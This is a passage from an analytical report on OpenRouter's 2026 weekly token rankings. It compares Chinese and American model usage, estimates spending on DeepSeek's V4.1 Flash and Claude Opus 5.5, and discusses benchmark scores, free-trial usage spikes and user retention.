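Chinese models had also led earlier in the year, first in February according to a headline from 1 March. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026) then reported a second consecutive week in the lead, with 4.69 trillion tokens to the American models' 3.294 trillion. Since the current count starts in late April, American models must have retaken the lead at least once in between.

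The lead has varied widely:

| Week | Chinese tokens divided by American tokens |
|---|---|
| 9 to 15 March | 1.4 |
| 4 to 10 May | 2.1 |
| 20 to 26 July | 14.1 |
| 3 to 9 August | 3.7 |
| 7 to 13 September | 2.8 |
| 19 to 25 October | 4.2 |
| 23 to 29 November | 9.1 |
| 30 November to 6 December | 6.4 |

The July figure is so high because only one American model was on the chart that week. When a model drops off the chart, its country's sum no longer includes any of its tokens, even if its total fell only slightly. Two weeks later, with GPT-5.6 Luna in fifth place, the ratio had fallen to 3.7.

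The number of models in the comparison also changed. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) counted nine models for the week of 16 November and reported 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models. A week later, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) counted ten and reported 114.86 trillion for the week of 16 November. The American total stayed at 19.21 trillion, so the extra model raised the ratio of Chinese to American tokens from 5.8 to 6.0.

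A count of the top twenty would probably show the same run, with a smaller lead. Even the May ratio of 2.1 would be about 1.4 if the wider count cut it by a third, as it did in August and October. The run does not hold if requests are counted, because American makers led in the week of 30 November.

### What changed in a year

A year earlier, American models were ahead of Chinese ones. In the week of 27 October 2025, a Grok model from Elon Musk's xAI ranked first, and nearly all the models on the chart came from outside China. Four weeks later, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, and the week after that the top nine included no Chinese models.

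OpenRouter's weekly total grew about 34-fold over the year to late October 2026, from 5.51 trillion tokens to 188 trillion. Chinese models' share rose, which 第一财经 described as traffic moving steadily to them, but American models did not lose tokens overall. The three American models in the October top nine processed four times as many tokens as all of OpenRouter had a year earlier. The six Chinese models accounted for about half of the growth in OpenRouter's total. Much of the rise in Chinese models' share therefore came from new work, although some developers may also have moved existing work to them.

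Growth looks much smaller when measured in requests rather than tokens. 央广网 reported a total of 8.16 billion text requests in the week of 30 November, about seven times the roughly 1.1 billion a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, tokens grew about 38-fold, from 6.18 trillion to 235 trillion, and the average request grew about fivefold, from 5,600 tokens to 28,800. A country whose models handled more of the long agent requests would have gained much more in tokens than in requests.

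### Chinese models on American computers

The national totals go by the company that made the model. They do not depend on who runs it or where the customer is.

This matters most for models with open weights. On 23 November, OpenRouter listed Google, CoreWeave, Together, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, all American companies, among the providers of the September version. If a developer in Texas sends a request to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Google's computers, the tokens count as Chinese, although Google receives the payment.

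The Chinese providers on the list included Alibaba and Baidu. OpenRouter does not publish totals by the provider's country, so an unknown part of the 93.54 trillion tokens brought in revenue for American companies. At least the early revenue from the October version went to DeepSeek, its only provider at launch.

The provider also determines where the text goes. A company that does not want to send its code to China can exclude particular providers in OpenRouter's settings and have an American one run the September version. On release day, only DeepSeek ran the October version, so users had to send their text to DeepSeek or use another model. Choosing a region can be harder than choosing a company, since in late November OpenRouter's service for keeping requests within the European Union did not offer the September version.

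The nationality of a model's maker is sometimes unclear. In August, DoNews counted a model from a company based in both the United States and France as American. In the week to 27 September, it left an anonymous model called Space Bunny Alpha out of both the Chinese and American totals. That model had 12.2% of the top twenty's tokens, and Chinese models had 63.0%. It later turned out to be a Chinese model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Including it would have raised the Chinese share to about 75%.

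### Free models in the top nine

In the week of 19 October, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash accounted for 13.7 trillion tokens, or 15% of the Chinese total. If the third American model was the free Nemotron, free use made up about 26% of the American total. Excluding both leaves 79.84 trillion Chinese tokens and 16.62 trillion American ones. This raises the ratio from 4.2 to 4.8, so free offers do not explain the Chinese lead that week.

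Free models may explain the lead in March. The free variant of StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash accounted for 1.34 trillion tokens in the week of 9 March, when Chinese models were ahead by about 1.4 trillion. Without it, the Chinese and American totals would have been almost equal, though the American total may also have included free models.

Some models are offered for free without "free" in their names, as Space Bunny Alpha was during its trial. Some of the tokens listed under ordinary model names may therefore come from free trials, and use can change quickly when those trials end.

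### Is price the reason?

第一财经 attributed the shift to cost. It argued that companies still pay for the best foreign models when mistakes would be serious, but that price matters more for their large amount of routine, low-risk work. 刘 cited a similar view from UBS Securities, which said that customers used to consider only ability but now consider value for money.

The success of cheap American models supports this explanation. DoNews attributed GPT-5.6 Luna's rise to fifth place in August partly to its low price, and the model ranked first in mid-September. OpenAI then charged half of that model's promotional rate for its successor, GPT-6 Luna, which was the highest-ranked American model in October. If customers cared mainly about a model's nationality, OpenAI's price cut should have made less difference.

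According to 华侨网, DeepSeek's share of tokens also rose in May and June outside OpenRouter, on a similar service run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps.

The reason Chinese models are cheap is less clear. 华侨网 relayed three explanations from the Financial Times' Chinese edition: lower training costs, mixture-of-experts designs, and advantages in electricity and data centers. The mixture-of-experts explanation fits V4.1 Flash, which uses only about 1.4% of its main parameters for each prompt token. Cheap Chinese electricity is less convincing as a main reason, because the American company CoreWeave charges close to DeepSeek's off-peak prices for the September version.

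Price only partly explains how much a model is used, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was seventh in October, and in the week of 30 November its use rose 40%, the largest increase in the top ten.

The main reason to doubt that these figures show a wider shift is that OpenRouter probably has an unusually large share of customers who switch models easily. A company with a long contract, staff trained on one system and its own security checks may stay with an American model even when a Chinese one costs much less. If so, OpenRouter's ranking would react to prices sooner and more strongly than the rest of the market.

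Many customers also buy American models directly. According to Aubakirova and Midha, OpenAI's API alone handled about 60 trillion tokens a week in October 2025. That is nearly three times what the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine processed a year later. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies also sell directly, and OpenRouter's data cannot show which country's total would grow more if direct sales were included.

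## How much money and what quality the tokens represent

In the week of 19 October, Claude Opus 5.5 processed about a quarter as many tokens as DeepSeek's October version, but customers probably paid several times as much for the Opus tokens. OpenRouter publishes some data on spending by task but no dollar total for each model, so the amounts below are estimates.

### Spending by type of task

According to an OpenRouter chart reported by 第一财经, general tasks accounted for 32.1% of spending, agent work for 30.9% and code for 26.7%. The remaining 10.3% is probably data work, since OpenRouter's *Data API* documentation sorts tasks into code, data, agent and general.

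OpenRouter classifies only a sample of requests and leaves out those that fit no category, so these shares describe only the classified requests. The API gives each task's share of requests and tokens, but no dollar amounts. Agent programs send about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens, but the "agent" group doesn't include all of their requests, many of which are presumably classified as code.

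第一财经 looked more closely at spending on classification, a general task that includes sorting customer enquiries. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share, at 10.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4.1 Flash was the only Chinese model listed. The newspaper concluded that developers spend most on leading foreign models when a task requires accuracy.

That may be true, but an expensive model can lead in spending while processing a small share of the tokens. A new input token costs about 27 times as much on Opus 5.5 as on V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. V4.1 Flash would need only about 0.4% of classification spending to process as many tokens as Opus 5.5, and a model on the list probably had a larger share than that.

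Classification is only one part of the general group, so Opus 5.5's 10.3% share of classification is at most 3.3% of all classified spending. The classification figures alone can't establish 第一财经's claim that foreign models lead clearly across the chart.

### What Claude Opus 5.5 costs

*周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四* (张, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. That is a fifth less than the price of its predecessor, Opus 5.

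Most of an agent's prompt consists of cache hits, so their price matters too. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated 31 August, predates Opus 5.5 but covers closely related models. A cache hit costs 10% of the normal input price on Opus 5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1, a more expensive model. At those rates, a cache hit on Opus 5.5 would cost $0.40 or $0.10 per million tokens.

Anthropic also charges for putting text into the cache. Storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. For Opus 5.5, the five-minute rate would be $5 per million tokens. DeepSeek has no separate storage charge.

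### An estimate for the week

For a model with output share *o* and a share *h* of its prompt text cached, the average price per token is:

(1 − *o*) × [*h* × cache price + (1 − *h*) × new input price] + *o* × output price

The low, middle and high cases use these assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output share, both models | 1% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Prompt text cached, October version | 96% | 90% | 80% |
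| Prompt text cached, Opus 5.5 | 96% | 88% | 55% |
| Opus 5.5 cache hits, per million | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Opus 5.5 new input, per million | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| **Spending on the October version** | **$0.6 million** | **$1.2 million** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Spending on Opus 5.5** | **$3.7 million** | **$11.0 million** | **$25.6 million** |

An output share of 1% is typical of agents, and 3.6% allows for people using the models directly. For the October version, 96% is the cache-hit rate of agents on DeepSeek's own servers in September, and 90% is the September version's average across providers. For Opus 5.5, 88% is roughly the rate OpenRouter reported for agents using Claude Sonnet 5, and 55% comes from OpenRouter's *Claude Opus 4.5*, where hit rates at that older model's main providers ranged from 27% to 82%.

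The estimate applies DeepSeek's prices to all of the October version's tokens and assumes the tokens were spread evenly over the week. DeepSeek doubles its prices for 35 of the week's 168 hours, which raises the average price by 21%.

In the middle case, customers spent about nine times as much on Opus 5.5 as on the October version. A million tokens cost about $1.33 on Opus 5.5 and 3.5 cents on the October version. Even the low estimate of spending on Opus 5.5 is 1.75 times the high estimate for the October version, so Opus 5.5 very probably brought in more money despite ranking seventh by tokens.

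The estimates depend most on the share of cached text. In the middle case, varying only that share gives a range of $0.8 million to $1.8 million for the October version, while varying only the output share gives $1.0 million to $1.6 million. For Opus 5.5, the corresponding ranges are $8.0 million to $23.3 million and $9.4 million to $13.5 million.

Other published estimates use very different output shares. The website *Who's winning the AI race?* assumes that 1.5% of tokens are output. Codesota's *OpenRouter apps* (2026), which estimates app spending, assumes 28% and applies the normal price to all input. Codesota's method would give about $70 million for Opus 5.5 and $9 million for the October version in the week of 19 October.

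The $70 million is hard to believe. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) describes OpenRouter's fee as about 5% of spending. If the $140 million is OpenRouter's annual income from that fee, its customers were spending a total of about $54 million a week around June. Total spending may have grown by October, but spending on one model is unlikely to have exceeded the June total for all models.

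High spending on relatively few tokens predates this ranking. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 first by spending in April, at $25 million a month, but about fourth by tokens. The dollar figure is probably much too high for the same reasons, since the middle-case assumptions give about $4 million at that model's prices.

### Who receives the money

Spending on a model goes first to the company that runs it. The September version processed 18 trillion tokens in the same week, which would have cost customers about $0.7 million at the average prices they paid in early December, if 2% of the tokens were output. Much of that money probably went to other providers, and DeepSeek earns nothing from their sales. DeepSeek was the October version's only provider at launch, so it probably received most of the $1.2 million spent on that version, unless other providers quickly took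 over a large share.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude models through their cloud services, at the same standard prices for worldwide use. OpenRouter's *Claude Opus 5* lists several providers for that model. Anthropic's price list doesn't show what share of each sale the cloud companies keep, so Anthropic's revenue from Opus 5.5 could be noticeably lower than what customers spend.

OpenRouter's income also depends on spending rather than tokens. A 5% fee would bring in about $60,000 from the October version and $550,000 from Opus 5.5 in the middle case. Sacra estimated that OpenRouter's income per token had fallen by about 60% between March and June, as use shifted to cheaper models.

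A provider's profit is what remains of its revenue after it pays for chips, electricity and staff. These costs stay much the same whether a server is busy or idle. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, therefore stresses utilization, the share of capacity in use. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can process 2 billion tokens an hour. At 3.5 cents per million tokens, it earns $70 an hour at full capacity but only $17.50 at a quarter of capacity, which is less than it costs to run.

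The model's developer also has to recover the cost of research and training, while other providers of an open-weight model don't. Another provider could therefore profit from the September version at prices too low to fund DeepSeek's development of its successor.

At $1.2 million a week, the October version would bring in about $62 million a year through OpenRouter. That is less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's valuation in market reports, 500 billion yuan (about $75 billion). Investors who accept such a valuation must be counting on sales outside OpenRouter or on much higher revenue later.

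### How the models score

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index came out on 27 October, two days after the ranking week ended. According to DoNews, DeepSeek's October version scored 32, while Claude Opus 5.5 and models in the GPT-6 family took the first five places.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the score:

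- **Knowledge work:** business projects with thousands of source files, tasks across several office apps, and questions about long PDFs.
- **Coding:** changes to open-source software and tasks in a command-line terminal.
- **Science:** scientific tasks in a terminal and research-level physics problems.
- **General:** very hard exam questions and a test of factual knowledge that penalizes invented answers.

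Several tests give no credit for partly finished work. In the test on open-source software, a change that fails any essential check scores zero. This is a reasonable standard for code that a project will use, but it gives a model that completes most of a task the same score as one that does nothing.

DoNews reported that the gap between open and closed models, which had once narrowed to 3 points, was 26 points under version 5. The wider gap doesn't show that open models got worse, because the tests changed: version 5 has more private questions, which developers cannot train their models on. If open models had benefited more from public questions, their scores would have fallen more, but harder tasks could have had the same effect.

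Comparing scores from different versions of the index can also make a model update look like a setback. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists a score of 40 for the September release, using an earlier version of the index. The October release scored 32 on the new scale, although DeepSeek reported better results on every test it repeated. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps a gallery of language models, records the old and new scores separately for this reason.

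For comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Inkling 2 Mini, a new open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, a score of 20 in November. The October version is well ahead of that model but far behind the leaders.

One overall score also hides large differences between tasks. OpenRouter lists these results for the September version from two testing firms:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
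|---|---|---|
| MedScribe (Vals AI) | medical notes | 85.5% |
| AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis) | questions about long texts | 84.0% |
| LegalBench (Vals AI) | legal questions | 83.3% |
| AutomationBench-AA (Artificial Analysis) | tasks across business apps | 68.9% |
| GDP.pdf (Artificial Analysis) | professional questions about long PDFs | 12.8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (Artificial Analysis) | scientific work in a terminal | 9.0% |
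| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (Vals AI) | longer legal assignments | 6.7% |

The model can answer most short legal questions but rarely completes a long legal assignment. A developer who only needs answers to short questions loses little by choosing it over Opus 5.5.

### Do cheap models use more tokens for the same work?

If a cheap model needs several times as many tokens for each task, its lead in the token ranking exaggerates how much work it does. Cost per task can help check this because it depends on both the token price and the number of tokens used. Artificial Analysis calculates it from the token counts that providers report and each model's typical cache-hit rate.

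The September version scored 40 on the earlier index, and Grok 4.5, an American model, scored 39. A task cost $0.27 on the September version and $1.04 on Grok 4.5. The comparison used DeepSeek's peak prices, so the September version would have cost about half as much off-peak.

In the same comparison, Grok's tokens cost 6.6 times as much for a mix of 70% cache hits, 20% new input and 10% output, but its cost per task was only 3.9 times as high. This implies that the September version used about 1.7 times as many tokens per task as Grok. With a mix closer to that of agents on OpenRouter (88% cache hits, 11% new input and 1% output), the estimate is 2.8 times as many.

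Part of that difference may come from the effort settings. The September version ran at maximum effort and Grok 4.5 at "high", and higher effort uses more tokens.

A second comparison shows a smaller difference in token use. In August, The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported costs of three cents for V4 Flash and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The article described these as the cost of the whole set of tests, but they must be costs per task, since running the full index on the September version cost $477. For the same two mixes of tokens, V4 Flash would have used only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Fable 5 scored higher, though, so similar numbers of tokens did not produce equally good work.

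The October version had 4.1 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5. If it used between 1.1 and 2.8 times as many tokens for each task, it did roughly 1.5 to 3.6 times as many tasks of a similar size, so extra tokens per task probably explain only part of the lead. The estimate is rough because neither comparison includes Opus 5.5 or the October version.

They also don't cancel out the price advantage. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the V4 Flash release of 31 July cost about 60% less per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. The two models scored 50 and 51, respectively. The firm attributed much of the cost difference to DeepSeek's discount of about 98% on cache hits, compared with 90% at most other companies.

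### Does the harder work go to expensive models?

The other explanation is that developers send routine work to cheap models and pay more for difficult tasks. Sacra reported in June that developers were increasingly replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. Venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) similarly concluded from OpenRouter's data for the previous year that developers kept using closed models for their most important work, even when open ones were far cheaper.

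This explanation fits the September version's test results, which were good on many short tasks and bad on long professional ones, and the prices that some customers pay for long tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put the average cost at $17.79 per task in its business-project test, where a model might have to produce a report from a large collection of company files. Customers have little reason to pay that much for work a cheaper model can do reliably.

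The classification data fit less well. Developers spent more on sorting customer enquiries with Opus 5.5 than with any other model, although the work sounds routine. Some sorting mistakes may be serious, and some developers may use one model for everything. OpenRouter's categories group tasks by subject rather than difficulty, so they don't show whether the requests sent to Opus 5.5 were harder.

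The cost of checking results gives developers a practical reason to divide work this way. The 50-step coding task described earlier costs about $0.04 on V4.1 Flash and $2.42 on Opus 5.5, including the charge for storing text. Suppose V4.1 Flash succeeds in 30% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 60%. If an automatic test catches every failure and the agent can try again, each completed task costs $0.14 on V4.1 Flash and about $4 on Opus 5.5.

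If a person has to check each attempt, at $5 of their time per check, the cost is $16.80 with the cheap model and $12.40 with Opus 5.5. With these success rates, Opus 5.5 is cheaper once a check costs more than about $2.30, or a little over two minutes for someone paid $60 an hour. Repeated attempts help only if the cheap model has a real chance of success, so tasks it can't do at all go to a more expensive model or to a person.

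## Whether the rise lasted

Use of the October version tripled in the five weeks after the week of the 801% rise, reaching 100 trillion tokens in the week ending 29 November, the model's sixth week in first place. That was about 40% of all the tokens OpenRouter processed, and 刘 reported it as a record for any model on the service. Very little of this later growth came from developers switching from the September version.

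### Week by week

| Week | October version | September version | Both versions | Change in both | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 25 October | 33.6 | 18.0 | 51.6 | +41% | 188 |
| 26 October to 1 November | 48.1 | 14.9 | 63.0 | +22% | 194 |
| 2 to 8 November | 56.0 | 17.6 | 73.6 | +17% | 210 |
| 9 to 15 November | 59.2 | 15.5 | 74.7 | +1% | 211 |
| 16 to 22 November | 65 | 15.4 | 80.4 | +8% | 210 |
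| 23 to 29 November | 100 | 13.5 | 113.5 | +41% | 252 |

(Totals are in trillions of tokens.)

The November totals come from weekly reports on OpenRouter's data. DoNews covered the week ending 1 November, 张 covered the week ending 8 November, and DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* covered the week ending 15 November. Yicai Global covered the week ending 22 November, and *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026) covered the week ending 29 November.

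Yicai Global reported that the October version's usage rose 16% in the week to 22 November, but that week's total of 65 trillion tokens was 10% higher than the previous week's. It was 16% higher than the total from two weeks earlier, so the article may have used that older figure by mistake.

From 25 October to 29 November, the October version's weekly total grew by 66.4 trillion tokens, while the September version's fell by 4.5 trillion. If the September version's total would otherwise have stayed the same, switching from it to the October version accounts for at most 7% of the growth, compared with up to half in the week of the 801% rise.

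The September version lost 3.1 trillion tokens in the week to 1 November, only about a fifth of what the October version gained, although DoNews attributed much of the rise to migration from the September version. DoNews also credited DeepSeek's unchanged API name, but the October version had a new name on OpenRouter.

A shift in usage from older DeepSeek models doesn't explain the growth either. The two older models in the top twenty processed about 7.7 trillion tokens in the week to 18 October and still processed about 5.5 trillion in the week four weeks later.

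On balance, the growth did not come at the expense of other companies' models. Usage of all models other than V4.1 Flash rose from 136.4 trillion tokens in the week to 25 October to 138.5 trillion in the week to 29 November, so the two versions of V4.1 Flash account for about 97% of OpenRouter's growth over those five weeks. Other models might have grown more without V4.1 Flash, and some of the work may have come from outside OpenRouter, for example from developers who used to buy directly from a provider.

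In the week to 6 December, OpenRouter's overall total fell by 17 trillion tokens to 235 trillion, according to the Yicai report that 央广网 carried. It had risen by 42 trillion the week before. The total does not show how much of the fall came from the October version.

### What caused the jump to 100 trillion?

The October version gained 35 trillion tokens in the week to 29 November, more than its total in the week of the 801% rise. Neither 宋 nor 刘 gave a specific cause. 刘 mentioned customers' growing interest in value for money, but that can't explain a 54% rise in one particular week. The possible causes are a price cut, a free offer or a very large customer, but there is no good evidence for any of them.

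On 24 November, the October version's listed price on OpenRouter fell from $0.15 to $0.03 per million input tokens and from $0.60 to $0.20 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Both prices were back at their old levels two days later.

But earlier cuts had no comparable effect. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026) recorded an input price of $0.006 from 9 to 13 November. Use rose by less than 6% that week. The listed input price stayed below $0.04 from 14 to 22 November, and use rose by 10% in the week to 22 November. For a two-day cut to produce 35 trillion extra tokens, use would have had to nearly triple on those days, to about 27 trillion tokens a day.

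overfeed.news is also a weak source. It reported the V4 Flash release of 31 July as news in late November, and it attributes every price change to DeepSeek, although other companies also sell the model. The price-comparison site ModelIndex.ai, in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed 11 providers on the morning after the release, with input prices from $0.05. The tracker may simply have followed whichever provider was cheapest that day. Its price history also leaves out cache hits, which make up most of an agent's tokens.

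A free offer on OpenRouter itself would normally have appeared as a separate ":free" entry, and the October version's entry was a paid one. But the maker of an app that uses OpenRouter could have paid for the tokens and given its users the model for free, much as OpenCode did on its own platform in August. Those tokens would look like ordinary paid use in the ranking.

One very large customer could also account for the rise. An extra 35 trillion tokens a week is 5 trillion a day, which about 3,900 agents could generate if they repeated the 50-step coding task nonstop. At the average price estimated earlier for the October version, the extra tokens would cost about $1.2 million a week, which many companies could afford.

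If the customer was a public app, OpenRouter's list of apps should show it. The largest app, Hermes Agent, sent 13 trillion tokens to all models combined in the week to 15 November, so an app that added 35 trillion would have ranked first. A company that doesn't identify itself in its requests would not appear on the list.

Tencent's Hy4 flash also grew quickly that week, from 10.2 trillion tokens to 26.6 trillion. (宋 and 刘 both give the rise as 47%, but by these totals it was 161%.) It had come out on Monday 16 November, so little of the increase came from comparing a full week with a partial one. Hy4 flash's prices for new input and output are half of V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, and its price for cache hits is the same. The October version made its largest gain in tokens while this cheaper competitor was also growing.

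Other models together lost a net total of about 9 trillion tokens that week. Even if all that work moved to the October version, about 26 trillion of its 35 trillion extra tokens were additional traffic for OpenRouter. So customers probably brought a lot of new work to the service, whatever the reason.

### Other sudden rises in 2026

Large weekly increases are common on OpenRouter, and many of them reversed within weeks:

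| Model | Free, new or renamed? | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | paid, at a promotional price | 17.4 trillion, mid-September | outside the top twenty by 18 October |
| Space Bunny Alpha | free, new and anonymous | more than 25 trillion, week to 4 October | 4.2 trillion a week later |
| Step 5 Preview | new, with a free period | about 11.5 trillion, week to 18 October | 6.41 trillion, week to 15 November |
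| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Space Bunny Alpha renamed, free at first | 13.7 trillion, week to 25 October | 3.38 trillion, week to 15 November |
| Crouton Alpha | free, new and anonymous | 4.27 trillion, week to 8 November | outside the top twenty a week later |

Space Bunny Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 23 September without a developer's name. By the end of that week it was in third place with 13.9 trillion tokens, according to DoNews. Someone found that its token counts for 50 pieces of text all matched those of MiniMax's models, which suggested it used MiniMax's tokenizer.

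The model then reached first place in the week to 4 October. Its total must have been above 25 trillion tokens, because the September version had about that many. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that the September version rose 60% to 41 trillion the following week. Space Bunny Alpha lost more than 80% of its use in that same week and dropped to tenth place. By 18 October it had left the top twenty, a decline DoNews attributed to fading curiosity.

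On 19 October MiniMax released the model under its own name, M3.1 Flash, with a free variant, and use rose again to 13.7 trillion tokens. When the free period ended, use fell by about 55% to 6.23 trillion, then to 5.01 trillion and 3.38 trillion in the next two weeks. It later recovered to roughly 5 trillion in the week to 29 November. This is an estimate based on the national total 宋 gave for that week, which leaves 9.47 trillion tokens for M3.1 Flash in seventh place and Kimi K3.1 Pro in eighth combined. The model's use thus rose and fell twice in two months, and the model was free during both rises.

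Meta similarly offered Crouton Alpha free from 3 November. Six days later, it identified the model as an early version of Muse Ember and began charging $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. In Muse Ember's first paid week, its usage fell by at least 30%, to less than 3 trillion tokens.

Some models stayed in heavy use after a free or anonymous trial. Zhipu tested GLM 5.3 Flash in August under the name Ox Alpha, and the released model was still processing about 12 trillion tokens a week in late November. Weekly usage of StepFun's Step 5 Preview fell by about 70% in one week in October and rose by 72% the next. DoNews thought the rise might reflect users who stayed after the free period. In mid-November, the model was processing 6.41 trillion tokens a week, a little over half of its peak.

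A paid model can also fall quickly in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna rose by 738% at the start of August and ranked first in mid-September. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price, and within a month GPT-5.6 Luna was outside the top twenty. GPT-6 Luna processed 6.21 trillion tokens in the week to 18 October, so the two models together processed less than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's highest weekly total. Some customers must have cut their use or switched to another company's model.

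The most similar increase was for Tencent's Hy3, whose weekly token use rose by more than 999% to 3.94 trillion in the week to 26 July. Tencent had released Hy3 on 6 July after a preview, so it was new, although 华尔街见闻 did not describe it as free. The previous week's count began a full week after the release, so a short launch week cannot explain the percentage. Hy3's seven-day total on 5 August was 5.01 trillion, the same as a week earlier, so the gain had lasted at least until then but growth had stopped.

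Tencent's later models show that a new version can replace an old one almost completely. Hy4 processed 18.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November. Two weeks later, with Hy4 flash available, it was outside the top ten with less than 4.4 trillion. By contrast, DeepSeek's September version still ranked third six weeks after the October update.

Unlike most of these models, the October version was a paid update to a model that already ranked first. It had no free period on OpenRouter, so it could not lose users when one ended. It could still lose its place to a cheaper successor or competitor, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

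### Do early users stay? The "glass slipper" finding

Aubakirova and Midha measured how long people keep using a model. They grouped users by the month they first used it and calculated the share of each group still active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few early ones did not. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, and the share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro's June 2025 group.

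They call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. In their explanation, some developers have a task that no available model can do well enough or cheaply enough, so they try each new release until one fits. They then build their software around that model and have little reason to switch, even when better ones appear. People who arrive later are mostly experimenting and soon leave. With GPT-4o mini, for example, only users who started in the launch month stayed in large numbers.

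The retention data support the first half of this explanation better than the second. They show that some early groups stayed longer, but not why they did. A company might keep a model because it solved a hard problem or because nobody had time to replace it.

The falls of Space Bunny Alpha and Crouton Alpha fit the idea that most people try a new model and leave. GLM 5.3 Flash could be a case of users finding a lasting fit, but its ranking alone can't show that. As DoNews noted, it is hard to tell how much of the current demand for the model carried over from the anonymous trial. GPT-5.6 Luna fits the idea less well, because many developers used it heavily and paid for it, yet its use collapsed within weeks of a cheaper model's release.

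None of these cases is a proper test, because the study measured users and the ranking is based on tokens. A model could lose 60% of its users and still process more tokens if the remaining 40% ran more agents. It could also lose half its tokens if one large customer left. If a single company caused the November jump, the October version's weekly total could fall by a third with no noticeable change in the number of users.

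Aubakirova and Midha found that some users of DeepSeek's earlier models left and came back. Despite heavy use, these models had no stable early group of users that they could find, and so did not show the glass slipper pattern. Among people who started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share who were active rose again around the third month, and a later group of DeepSeek V3 users showed a similar rise around the second. Aubakirova and Midha call this a "boomerang effect" and think these users tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. A price change or a problem with another service could also have brought them back.

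The October version is too new for the same test. Its first users won't reach their fifth month until March 2027, and DeepSeek may have replaced it by then. Users who switch to V4.1-Pro or another DeepSeek model would count as lost, even though DeepSeek would have kept them as customers.
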